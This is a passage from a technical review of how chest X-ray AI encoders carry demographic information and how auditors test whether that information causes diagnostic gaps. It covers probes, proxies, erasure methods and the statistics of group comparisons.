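This shows that the features contain information that radiologists do not normally read from an X-ray, but the comparison favoured the probe. The probe had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. The radiologists also had to choose one category for each attribute, whereas the probe gave graded scores, which usually produce a higher AUROC. The published interval for Black patients, 0.77 to 0.78, is far too narrow for 480 images. With only 120 images from Black patients, the 95% interval should run from about 0.73 to 0.83.

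Because CheXzero also accepts text, the team could compare each image with sentences such as "The patient's gender is male" without training a probe. This method predicted most attributes better than chance but worse than logistic regression, so the measured strength of encoding depends on how the auditor reads the features.

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero's diagnoses with radiologists' on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists overall, with an AUROC of 0.938 for pleural effusion, for example. But its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did for all three findings in the main comparison. The racial part of this result is based on few patients. If the test images have the same racial mix as the rest of CheXpert, only about 36 show Black patients.

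The larger collections provide stronger evidence. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, the gap in missed findings between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of the 48 findings examined, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45. A conventional supervised network also had gaps, which were larger than CheXzero's on MIMIC-CXR but generally smaller on the four other collections.

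Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoded demographics might drive the diagnostic gaps, but their probe cannot test that.

### Proxies

A probe can predict a patient's demographic group without detecting anything specific to that group. Radiographers take frontal chest X-rays in two ways. In the posteroanterior view, the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. In the anteroposterior view, it enters through the front of the chest, often because the patient is too ill to stand and needs a portable machine.

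Suppose radiographers use the anteroposterior view for 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and an embedding records only the view. Pick one patient at random from each group:

- With probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the patient from A has the anteroposterior view and the patient from B doesn't, so the probe ranks them correctly.
- With probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, it is the other way round, and the probe ranks them wrongly.
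- In the remaining 0.44 of cases, the two patients have the same view and the same score. AUROC counts a tie as half.

The AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, although the embedding contains nothing about the group except the view. For any yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' shares.

The same calculation works for real proxies. In the MIMIC-CXR sample from Glocker and colleagues' paper on algorithmic encoding, women account for 60% of Black patients' images and 43% of White patients' images. An embedding that recorded only sex would predict race with an AUROC of 0.58. In CheXpert, Black and White patients differ in age by eight years. If ages in both groups are normally distributed with the published standard deviation of 17 years, age alone gives an AUROC of 0.63. Encoders capture sex and age well, so they would score above chance on race even if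 they captured nothing else related to it.

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether several proxies could explain how their image networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels alone with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65, while the image networks exceeded 0.95. The networks' performance also stayed high on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital. These proxies therefore cannot account for most of what the networks detected. The argument is weaker for frozen encoders, whose race scores start at about 0.7, not far above what the proxies achieve alone.

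The combined model also left out view position. Gichoya and colleagues thought the hospitals behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert imaged patients the same way regardless of race, but Sutariya and Petersen cite later work that found that view position contributes heavily to race recognition. In their own experiment, Sutariya and Petersen removed side views, kept one image per patient and built a MIMIC-CXR test set with equal numbers of positive cases of each disease in four racial groups. A probe on a frozen disease-detection network then reached only 0.64 for race, and 0.62 on CheXpert. Kim and colleagues found a much higher average of 0.83, although their encoders and racial categories also differed. Sutariya and Petersen's data still included both kinds of frontal view, so view position may explain part of the 0.64.

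Findings for ultrasound are similar. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from heart scans at more than one institution. Race predictions transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

An auditor can check for proxies by calculating the AUROC separately within each view, hospital or age band. In the worked example, the AUROC would be 0.5 within either view. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, tests whether its probes exploit the position of each state in a chain of reasoning by shuffling the labels only among states at the same position. A medical auditor could similarly shuffle race labels only among patients with the same view. In the worked example, a control probe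 trained on the shuffled labels would also score 0.70, which would show that the original probe had found nothing beyond the view.

A score traced to view position can still point to a risk of harm, because a head could use the view to treat the groups differently. But a good encoder may need to keep the view, since it can be associated with disease. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* covers 112,104 radiographs, in which the odds of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high in anteroposterior images, after adjustment for age and sex.

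### What the race labels record

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and use patients' own reports of it. A radiograph can't contain such a category directly, only physical or technical features that correlate with it. This is more obvious for insurance type, which is not an anatomical trait. *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* tested for insurance type, age, sex and ethnicity in embeddings from Google's CXR Foundation and from BiomedCLIP.

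Race labels are coarse and incomplete. Race is unknown for 28% of the CheXpert patients in Gichoya and colleagues' study and 15% of those from MIMIC-CXR. Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently. Sutariya and Petersen treated them as a separate group, while Askari and Golnari used labels that counted them within other groups. Kim and colleagues assigned each patient the race category recorded most often across their hospital admissions. Race scores from different studies may therefore measure distinctions between different groups.

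Random errors in the labels make encoding look weaker than it is. If 10% of the patients recorded in each of two groups belong to the other, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.82. Systematic errors can make encoding look stronger. For example, if one hospital records race differently from another, a probe can raise its score by recognising the hospital.

### What a failed probe leaves open

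A successful probe establishes that the embedding contains the information, whether directly or through a proxy. A failed probe proves much less.

A probe may be too simple to detect demographic encoding. When Askari and Golnari removed the linear traces of sex, race and age from RAD-DINO's embeddings, the linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but an MLP still reached 0.994. The sample may also be too small. With 50 patients in each group, a measured AUROC of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.71, which is consistent with either no encoding or a substantial amount. This problem is worse when an interface returns tens of thousands of features per image, as CXR Foundation does, because a probe can then easily overfit a small sample.

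The information may also be in a part of the model that the interface doesn't expose. An encoder processes an image in many layers, and developers usually return only the last layer's output or a compressed version of it. If an earlier layer encoded sex in the difference between two features, and the interface returned only their sum, no probe could recover sex from that output. In real models, adapters that combine several layers have revealed more race information than the final layer alone. An auditor with embedding access can therefore show, at most, that the kinds of probe they tried can't recover an attribute from the returned vector.

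## Does encoding show that diagnoses depend on the attribute?

A high probe score for sex does not show whether a diagnostic head uses sex, because the probe and the head have separate weights. If the head is linear, simple geometry is enough to determine whether it does.

### What a linear head ignores

Let d be women's average embedding minus men's. In a linear head with weights w, women's average score differs from men's by w · d. If w · d = 0, the average scores are equal, however easily a probe can detect the difference in embeddings.

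The head in the earlier example, which added two features whose difference encoded sex, meets this condition because d = (2, −2) and both weights are 1, so w · d = 0. If training had produced weights of 0.9 and 1 instead, the head would add 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 to women's totals, lowering a score of 0.50 to 0.45.

A head's dependence on sex can harm patients even when the shift is this small and barely changes AUROC. In a hypothetical population with equal numbers of men and women, 40% of the men and 30% of the women have the disease. Within each sex, totals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 among both sick and healthy patients, and sick patients average 1.5 more than healthy ones. Lowering every woman's total by 0.2 raises the overall AUROC from 0.856 to 0.858, because women are less often ill. But at a shared threshold that gives a false positive rate of 0.20 among men,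 the head misses 32 of every 100 sick women and 26 of every 100 sick men. Without the shift, it would miss 26 of every 100 in both groups.

Glocker and colleagues' paper on algorithmic encoding describes three ways in which disease and an attribute can be related inside a network. They may use separate features, in which case a probe on the disease features fails. They may share features but need different weights, as when w · d = 0. Or their directions may overlap, so that predicting the disease partly predicts the attribute. A probe succeeds in both of the last two cases, and its score doesn't distinguish them.

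To demonstrate this, they tested how well the features of several versions of the same network predicted race on CheXpert. The AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.78 when the network had been trained to detect disease in all patients and 0.79 when it had been trained on White patients only. It was also 0.78 when the network had been trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 when its weights were random. The network trained only on photographs can't have learned to use race for diagnosis, yet its features predicted race about as well as those of the disease detectors.

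### Taking the attribute out

If a head relies on an attribute, removing the attribute from the embeddings should change the head's predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's internal representation and measured how its word predictions changed. An auditor of a closed medical encoder can do the same with embeddings alone, because the auditor trains the head.

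The simplest method is residualisation. The auditor fits a regression that predicts each feature from the attribute, then subtracts the prediction. For a two-group attribute, this amounts to

z′ = z − (a − p) d,

where a is 1 for women and 0 for men, and p is the share of women. If a feature averages 5 for men and 3 for women, a man with a value of 6 and a woman with a value of 4 are both 1 above their group's average, so they end up with the same value.

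Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, replaces the recorded attribute with an estimate made from the embedding itself. With μ for the average embedding and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, the two-group version is

z′ = z − g(z) d, where g(z) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. It also proves that the method makes these averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings among linear edits of this kind. The auditor needs recorded attributes to estimate d, but not to apply the edit to a new patient. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used for fitting.

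Both methods can reduce a linear probe's performance to close to chance. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023), residualisation cut the AUROC for sex prediction from 0.979 to 0.507 on one set of MIMIC-CXR embeddings.

### Strong encoding, little dependence

Kim and colleagues carried out the largest removal test on chest X-ray embeddings. They examined 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 conditions recorded in the patients' hospital diagnosis codes. They used embeddings from six encoders, none of which had trained on MIMIC-CXR. For each attribute, they residualised the embeddings to remove it and retrained linear heads for ten findings. They defined dependence as the resulting drop in the head's AUROC. The table gives averages over the encoders and findings.

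| Attribute | How well a probe predicts it | Drop in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | AUROC 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Age | Explains 56% of the variation | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | AUROC 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUROC 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | Below 0.001 |

Probes detected sex better than any other attribute, but removing it made almost no difference to performance. Removing heart failure reduced performance the most, even though it was harder to detect.

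The best predictor of dependence was how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding in the patient records. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio. If 50% of images from patients with heart failure show fluid in the lungs and 25% of other patients' images do, the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 3, and the odds ratio is 3. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 51% of the variation in dependence, and adding encoding strength raised that by less than one percentage point. The choice of encoder also made little difference, since attributes ranked in nearly the same order in all six.

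Kim and colleagues infer that an auditor should start with the attributes most closely associated with the finding at the hospital in question, rather than those a probe detects best. This is sensible, but the evidence comes from one American hospital with many intensive-care and emergency patients. When they fitted the relationship between association and dependence on nine findings at a time and applied it to the tenth, it predicted dependence better than a simple average for only six of the ten. No other public chest X-ray collection has the linked diagnosis codes needed to repeat the test.

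They also checked whether removal made the heads fairer. Across the six encoders, the AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups averaged 0.071. It was 0.070 after they removed race, and 0.079 after they removed race, heart failure and atrial fibrillation together. Part of that gap is probably noise, because the highest of four estimates would exceed the lowest even if the groups didn't differ, and the groups' average AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered overall AUROC by 0.026 but left the average gaps between sexes and between age groups unchanged.

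### Erasure and missed disease in younger patients

Askari and Golnari got a different result. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from CheXpert embeddings, then trained small neural networks as heads. They measured fairness by the underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients whom the head labels "no finding". The table gives each group's rate minus its reference group's rate. The reference group is patients aged 60 to 80 for the age groups and White patients for Black patients.

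| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

Before erasure, the heads on BiomedCLIP embeddings misclassified sick patients as healthy far more often when they were under 40 than when they were older. Erasure removed about two thirds of that gap with BiomedCLIP and about a quarter of it with RAD-DINO. The racial gap on BiomedCLIP halved, but the confidence interval was too wide to rule out no change. Gaps between the sexes were near zero throughout. Erasure lowered diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

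A plausible explanation for the age result is that younger patients are more often healthy, so a head that uses age will tend to raise their "no finding" scores, even when they are ill. The difference between the encoders fits this explanation. After erasure, a nonlinear probe could barely predict age from BiomedCLIP (AUROC 0.56) but reached 0.69 with RAD-DINO, where the gap shrank less. Erasure did not help patients over 80, whose BiomedCLIP gap went from −0.027 (a small advantage) to +0.035 (a small disadvantage).

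The experiment's confidence intervals rest on only three training runs. Askari and Golnari erased all three attributes at once, so they can't show that removing age alone would have had the same effect. They tested erasure only on CheXpert, and the age gaps followed a different pattern in NIH ChestX-ray14, the other collection they audited.

The disagreement with Kim and colleagues is probably largely due to the choice of measure. They compared AUROC within each group before and after removal. Adding the same amount to every young patient's score leaves the AUROC among young patients unchanged, but it moves some of them across the threshold, which changes the underdiagnosis rate. The studies also differed in their heads, patients and the attributes they removed.

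Askari and Golnari used the same embeddings to study membership inference, a privacy attack that works out whether a patient's record was in a model's training data. They trained 200 heads, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how well the heads' scores revealed who had been included. Patients whose demographics were easier to read from the embeddings were no more vulnerable to the attack than others. Erasing demographic information didn't reduce the risk either. With RAD-DINO and a neural-network head, the attack's AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. The head and its training mattered much more. A linear head lowered the AUROC to 0.694 with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. A model therefore still needs a privacy test after demographic information is removed. These attacks test for patients in the head's training data, so they don't reveal whose images the developer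 used to pretrain the encoder.

### How far to trust a removal test

A removal test can indicate dependence that the removal itself partly created, and it can miss dependence that affects patients.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how removal can exaggerate dependence. The study used 19,237 chest radiographs from a New Zealand hospital, where doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest tube. The attribute removed was the tube, not a demographic group. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube, so an accurate pneumothorax detector should give images with tubes higher scores on average. But after LEACE, every linear head must give the two groups the same average score on the fitting data. The head therefore has to lower its scores for images with tubes, and it then misses treated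 cases.

With RAD-DINO embeddings, forcing equal averages lowered the linear head's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural-network head lost only 0.021. When He and colleagues instead removed only the differences between images with the same diagnosis, the linear head kept an AUROC of 0.865. Most of the original drop therefore came from forcing equal averages and doesn't show that the linear head depended heavily on tubes. The same effect inflates the drop for any attribute associated with a finding, so the link that Kim and colleagues found between odds ratios and dependence is partly built into their method.

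A small drop in AUROC can mislead too. In the example with men and women, removing sex would have lowered AUROC by only 0.002, about as much as removing race did in the tests by Kim and colleagues. AUROC can even rise. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) tested embeddings that Google had published for MIMIC-CXR and confirmed that attributes such as race influenced predictions of pleural effusion. Removing those attributes then raised AUROC by 0.02. An auditor who looked only for a drop would have wrongly concluded that the predictions did not depend on them.

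Retraining the head after removing an attribute can also hide the original head's dependence on it, because the new head can give more weight to other signs of the same disease and recover most of the lost accuracy. That recovery shows only that a head can work without the attribute. To test the original head, the auditor can keep its weights fixed and compare each patient's scores on the original and edited embeddings. Comparing patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis prevents real differences in disease frequency from looking like dependence on the attribute.

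Linear removal also leaves nonlinear information about the attribute. After Kim and colleagues residualised their embeddings, a neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Their linear heads couldn't exploit what remained of the group averages, but a more complex head might use the other remaining information. To check their ranking, they erased five attributes with a nonlinear method. Erasing sex and race still had the least effect, which was not zero but about a fifth that of erasing heart failure.

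Some of those traces may come from residualisation itself. In the earlier example, the embedding records only the X-ray view, and the anteroposterior view is used for 80% of group A and 40% of group B. If the feature is 10 for that view and 0 for the other, the group averages are 8 and 4. After the auditor subtracts them, patients in group A have values of 2 or −8, and patients in group B have 6 or −4. The averages are now equal, so a linear probe learns nothing. But each value occurs in only one group, so it identifies the patient's group with certainty, which the original feature did not. He et al. found this kind of effect in practice when residualisation made it easier for a neural network to detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142. LEACE avoids the problem in this example because it never uses the patient's recorded group and would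 replace every value with the overall average.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions for showing that a language model uses information it encodes. The model must contain the information, and removing it must worsen performance. Removing it must also do more damage than removing an equal amount of random information, and adding it back must restore most of the performance. The random comparison matters most for methods that delete many directions, since removing one random direction out of 768 would rarely change a diagnosis.

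### Tests that retrain the encoder

An auditor who can train a model's weights can change how strongly it encodes an attribute. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, by Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, does this by attaching a second head that predicts age. During training, the age head's errors also adjust the encoder, which can make it represent age more clearly or, if the sign of the adjustment is reversed, less clearly. The team trained 125 versions of each model across a range of settings and checked whether the versions that encoded age more strongly were also less fair. They treated a consistent relationship as evidence of shortcut learning, meaning that the model relies on the attribute in a way that affects fairness but does little to improve accuracy.

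For pleural effusion, stronger age encoding was weakly correlated with lower fairness (a rank correlation with a magnitude of 0.22). The team then dropped selected patients from the training data so that the remaining patients with an effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When the two groups were balanced by age, the correlation was no longer significant. Encoding strength alone could not have revealed this, because among models that predicted age with an error of about nine years, error rates changed by about 2% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training.

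The same test found a correlation of 0.47 between race encoding and unfairness in detecting an enlarged heart. Some of the fairer versions were as accurate as the original, so reducing the unfairness didn't require losing accuracy. For acne in photographs of skin, performance varied sharply with age, but the team found no significant relationship with age encoding (absolute correlation 0.18, p = 0.07). The correlation for effusion was similar at 0.22, although it was significant (p = 0.02), so the two results differ less than their significance implies. The method also doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut causes.

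Glocker and colleagues used another test that requires trainable weights. They trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, reasoning that learning closely related tasks together should improve performance on each. The network detected disease about as accurately as one trained only on disease. In the combined network, sex dominated the first principal component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth, which suggests that the three mostly occupied different directions. In the disease-only network, they saw no obvious grouping by sex or race, but the effusion outputs for Black patients differed significantly from those for White and Asian patients. They reported no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak relationships.

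Outsiders who receive only embeddings from a developer can't do shortcut testing or this combined training. They can still residualise, apply LEACE and compare groups along the main components. They could also imitate part of shortcut testing by erasing an attribute in steps, say a quarter at a time, and checking whether the gaps between groups change each time. This would test heads built on the existing features, but it would not show what a different encoder would have learned.

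### Is encoding a warning sign?

Some researchers treat encoding as a likely cause of unfair diagnoses. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* claims in the heading above its probe results that encoding "leads to fairness gaps", and Yang and colleagues probed CheXzero to help explain its unequal error rates. They are partly right, because a head can't use information that its input doesn't contain, so dependence requires encoding. The results for an enlarged heart also show that weakening the encoding can make a model fairer.

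The objection is that encoding is too common to identify the dangerous models. Networks trained on photographs encode race, and networks with random weights do too, though more weakly. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, but a simple probe can miss encoded information, so its sensitivity may be less than perfect. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) applies the same caution to clinical models for tissue images.

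An auditor also may not know what they have removed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* suggests that networks recognise race in heart ultrasound through other differences between the patient groups. If so, erasing "race" would also erase traces of those differences, and a drop in accuracy might reflect the loss of useful medical information.

A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a particular head causes harm, and the auditor should test the head directly. The score is more reason for caution about the encoder itself, because other people will train new heads on it, and the fairness of those heads can depend heavily on their training data. In the effusion experiments, the same design produced nearly fair models when the patients' ages were balanced and very unfair ones when they were not. Even if a removal test shows that one hospital's head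 doesn't rely on age, another hospital whose records link age and disease more strongly could train a head that does.

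## What does a performance gap between patient groups show?

An auditor who tests a diagnostic head directly can compare its results between patient groups. If the model separates sick from healthy patients less well in one group, that group needs a better model. If it separates them equally well in both groups but gives one group lower scores overall, a different threshold may be enough.

### Equal ranking, unequal errors

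Suppose the scores of patients with and without a finding each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, patients without the finding average 0 and patients with it average 2. In group B, the averages are −0.5 and 1.5. For distributions like these,

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √2),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores with and without the finding, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The averages are 2 apart in both groups, so both AUROCs are 0.92. The table shows the error rates at a shared threshold of 1 and at a lower threshold of 0.5. It also includes a group C, whose averages are 0 and 1.5.

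| Group | AUROC | Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.92 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.86 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

At the shared threshold, the model misses 31 of every 100 sick patients in group B and 16 of every 100 in group A, but it also raises fewer false alarms in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 gives it the same error rates as group A. No threshold can give group C those error rates, because the model is worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in that group.

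At the shared threshold, Youden's J is 0.68 in group A and 0.62 in group B even though their AUROCs are equal, so a lower J doesn't prove that the ranking is worse. Equal AUROCs don't rule out a disadvantage either. Each group's AUROC compares only patients within that group, but a hospital that uses the scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first puts everyone in one queue. A sick patient from group B outscores a healthy patient from group A 86% of the time, compared with 96% when the sick patient is from group A and the healthy one is from group B.

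### Racial gaps within two hospitals

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest radiograph models in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* to find out which kind of gap is more common. Each model combined one of nine frozen public encoders with a logistic regression head for one of 13 findings. The team set each model's threshold to detect 80% of positive images in a validation set, then applied that threshold to every patient. They compared White, Black and Asian patients in two single-hospital collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and included Hispanic or Latino patients in MIMIC-CXR only. They calculated the gap as the highest group value minus the lowest.

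| Racial gaps within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Median critical value for AUROC | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant sensitivity gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant false positive gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
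| Median false positive gap | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median false positive gap expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

In the median model, the gap in false positive rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. Age and X-ray view explain only part of this gap. When the team compared patients of similar age who had the same view at the same hospital, the average racial gap in false positive rates was still significant in 88 models. Two of the nine encoders had been trained on some of the test images, but the pattern was the same without them. It also held in 299 further models, nearly all built on encoders the team had pretrained itself.

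A group with fewer false positives may also have more missed findings. In MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. The evidence from CheXpert is weaker, with 48 models compared with 39 expected. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13 of every 100 radiographs without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 for White patients. But they detected the finding in 50 of every 100 positive radiographs for Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70 for White patients. The models would produce this pattern if they gave Hispanic or Latino patients lower scores overall.

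Some models had significant false positive gaps between women and men in all the collections tested but ChestX-ray14, four of the five. AUROC gaps between women and men were significant only in PadChest, in 8 of 54 models, seven of them for detecting an enlarged heart. Significant AUROC gaps were more common between age groups, occurring within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so adjusting thresholds would not remove every age gap.

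### Why a non-significant gap does not establish equality

The critical value is roughly the smallest gap that would count as significant before any correction for the number of models. In MIMIC-CXR, its median for AUROC was 0.082, so a real gap smaller than that could easily go undetected. In the worked example, a group with an AUROC 0.082 below group A's would have a sensitivity of 0.66 instead of 0.84 at group A's false positive rate, which means the model would miss 18 more of every 100 sick patients.

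Lotfinia and colleagues also measured how often their test detects a real difference. They assigned race labels to patients at random, then added noise to the scores of the smallest group so that the models ranked its images less well. The test found a significant difference 64% of the time when the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.078, and 25% of the time when the median gap was 0.042. These trials combined patients from several hospitals, so the test is probably less sensitive within a single hospital.

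The amount of data also differs between measures. The Hispanic or Latino group has 552 test patients with 2,180 images. If 5% of those images showed a finding, the auditor would have 109 images for estimating sensitivity and 2,071 for estimating the false positive rate. The AUROC uses both sets, but the smaller one limits its precision. The false positive gaps may therefore be significant when the AUROC gaps are not partly because the false positive rate is estimated more precisely. The same caution applies to the team's 16 models for skin and retinal images. None had a significant AUROC gap, but the median critical value, which a gap must exceed to be significant, was 0.074 for skin type and 0.097 for ethnicity. The ethnicity comparison included only 104 Hispanic patients.

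An auditor who wants to claim that a model performs equally well for two patient groups needs an equivalence test. The auditor decides in advance how large a gap would be tolerable, say 0.03, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. With the usual 5% error rate, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups must lie entirely between −0.03 and 0.03. An interval from −0.02 to 0.08 would show neither a significant difference nor equality. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses equivalence tests with a margin of 10%, fixed in advance, to compare AI systems with each other and with human readers. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend such tests for comparing patient groups in datasets large enough to support them.

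### How chance and pooling produce gaps

The gap between the highest and lowest group values is almost always above zero, even if a model works equally well for everyone, because random error makes the groups' estimates differ. If four groups each have 100 patients without the finding and a true false positive rate of 0.20, each estimate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04. On average, the highest of the four estimates exceeds the lowest by about 2.06 standard errors, or 0.08. With ten groups of the same size, the average gap would be 0.12.

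Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that other common summaries of group differences are also too high on average. For the variance between groups, the expected value is

E[V_observed] = V_true + (1/K) Σ σ_k²,

where K is the number of groups and σ_k is the standard error for group k. In the example with four groups, the true variance is 0 but the observed variance averages 0.0016. An auditor can correct the estimate by subtracting the last term.

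Ordinary bootstrap intervals don't solve this problem, because resampling the test set adds a second layer of random error to the one already in the data. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true performance, the usual 95% intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value, zero. Intervals that corrected for both layers included it more than 99% of the time.

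In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, for example, a model that used RAD-DINO to detect a collapsed lung had a racial gap in AUROC of 0.041 over all test patients, with a 95% interval of 0.017 to 0.112. The interval excludes zero, yet the gap was far from significant (corrected p = 0.54). The team tested significance by resampling the patients 1,000 times and subtracting each group's actual AUROC from its resampled AUROC, so that only random error separated the groups. They then counted how often the remaining gap was at least as large as the observed one.

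Counting images instead of patients also causes false alarms. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 44,636 images of 11,179 patients, about four each. A model that misclassifies one image of a patient will often misclassify the others, so four images of one person carry less information than one image each of four people. If a patient's four images always had the same result, the true standard error would be twice the one calculated from the number of images.

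The team demonstrated the effect by shuffling race labels among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. A sound test should then give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. For gaps in false positive rate, a test that counted images did so 52% of the time, and the test that resampled patients 5% of the time. For gaps in AUROC, the figures were 13% and 6%.

Pooling data from different hospitals can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between patient groups. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 0.10 for everyone at one hospital and 0.30 for everyone at another. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B attend the first hospital, the pooled rates are 0.14 and 0.26, although neither hospital has a gap. In the data used by Lotfinia and colleagues, all Hispanic or Latino test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, and most Asian patients came from CheXpert. In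 the pooled data, the racial gap in AUROC was significant in 40 models, and the median false positive gap was 0.210. When the team instead averaged the gaps within the two hospitals, none of the AUROC gaps was significant. Pooling also makes a test more sensitive by adding patients, but that doesn't seem to explain the 40 results.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who present *meval*, a statistical toolbox for comparing patient groups, add that auditors need to correct for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 117 independent tests would produce about six significant results by chance. Combining attributes, for example to study Black women under 40, increases the number of tests and leaves fewer patients in each group.

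### Underdiagnosis and the dispute over its cause

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues started a debate about what error gaps mean with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They trained networks on each of MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and on all three combined. With the same threshold for every group, the underdiagnosis rate (the false positive rate for "no finding") in MIMIC-CXR was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those insured through Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups.

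The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively classifying underserved patients as healthy, rather than making more errors of every kind. Yang and colleagues later found the same inverse relationship in CheXzero. But any overall shift in a group's scores produces this pattern, as in groups A and B above, so auditors can't tell from the pattern what caused the shift.

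Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022) that the experiment could not distinguish bias in the models from bias in the data. They pointed to differences between groups in age, disease prevalence and the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses. In CheXpert, for instance, 7% of White women over 40 have the "no finding" label, compared with 21% of Black women under 40. They expected a single threshold to give unequal error rates across groups in such data.

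According to Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, a difference in how common disease is between groups does not by itself create a gap in sensitivity or false positive rate. If the images of sick patients are alike in every group, and so are the images of healthy patients, a model that sees only the image has the same rates in each group. Radiographs don't meet this condition, because they contain information about age, sex and race. For example, a model can use age to raise younger patients' "no finding" scores, and disease can be fainter in one group's images. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model usually performs unequally, so a gap does not prove that the developer could have built a fairer one.

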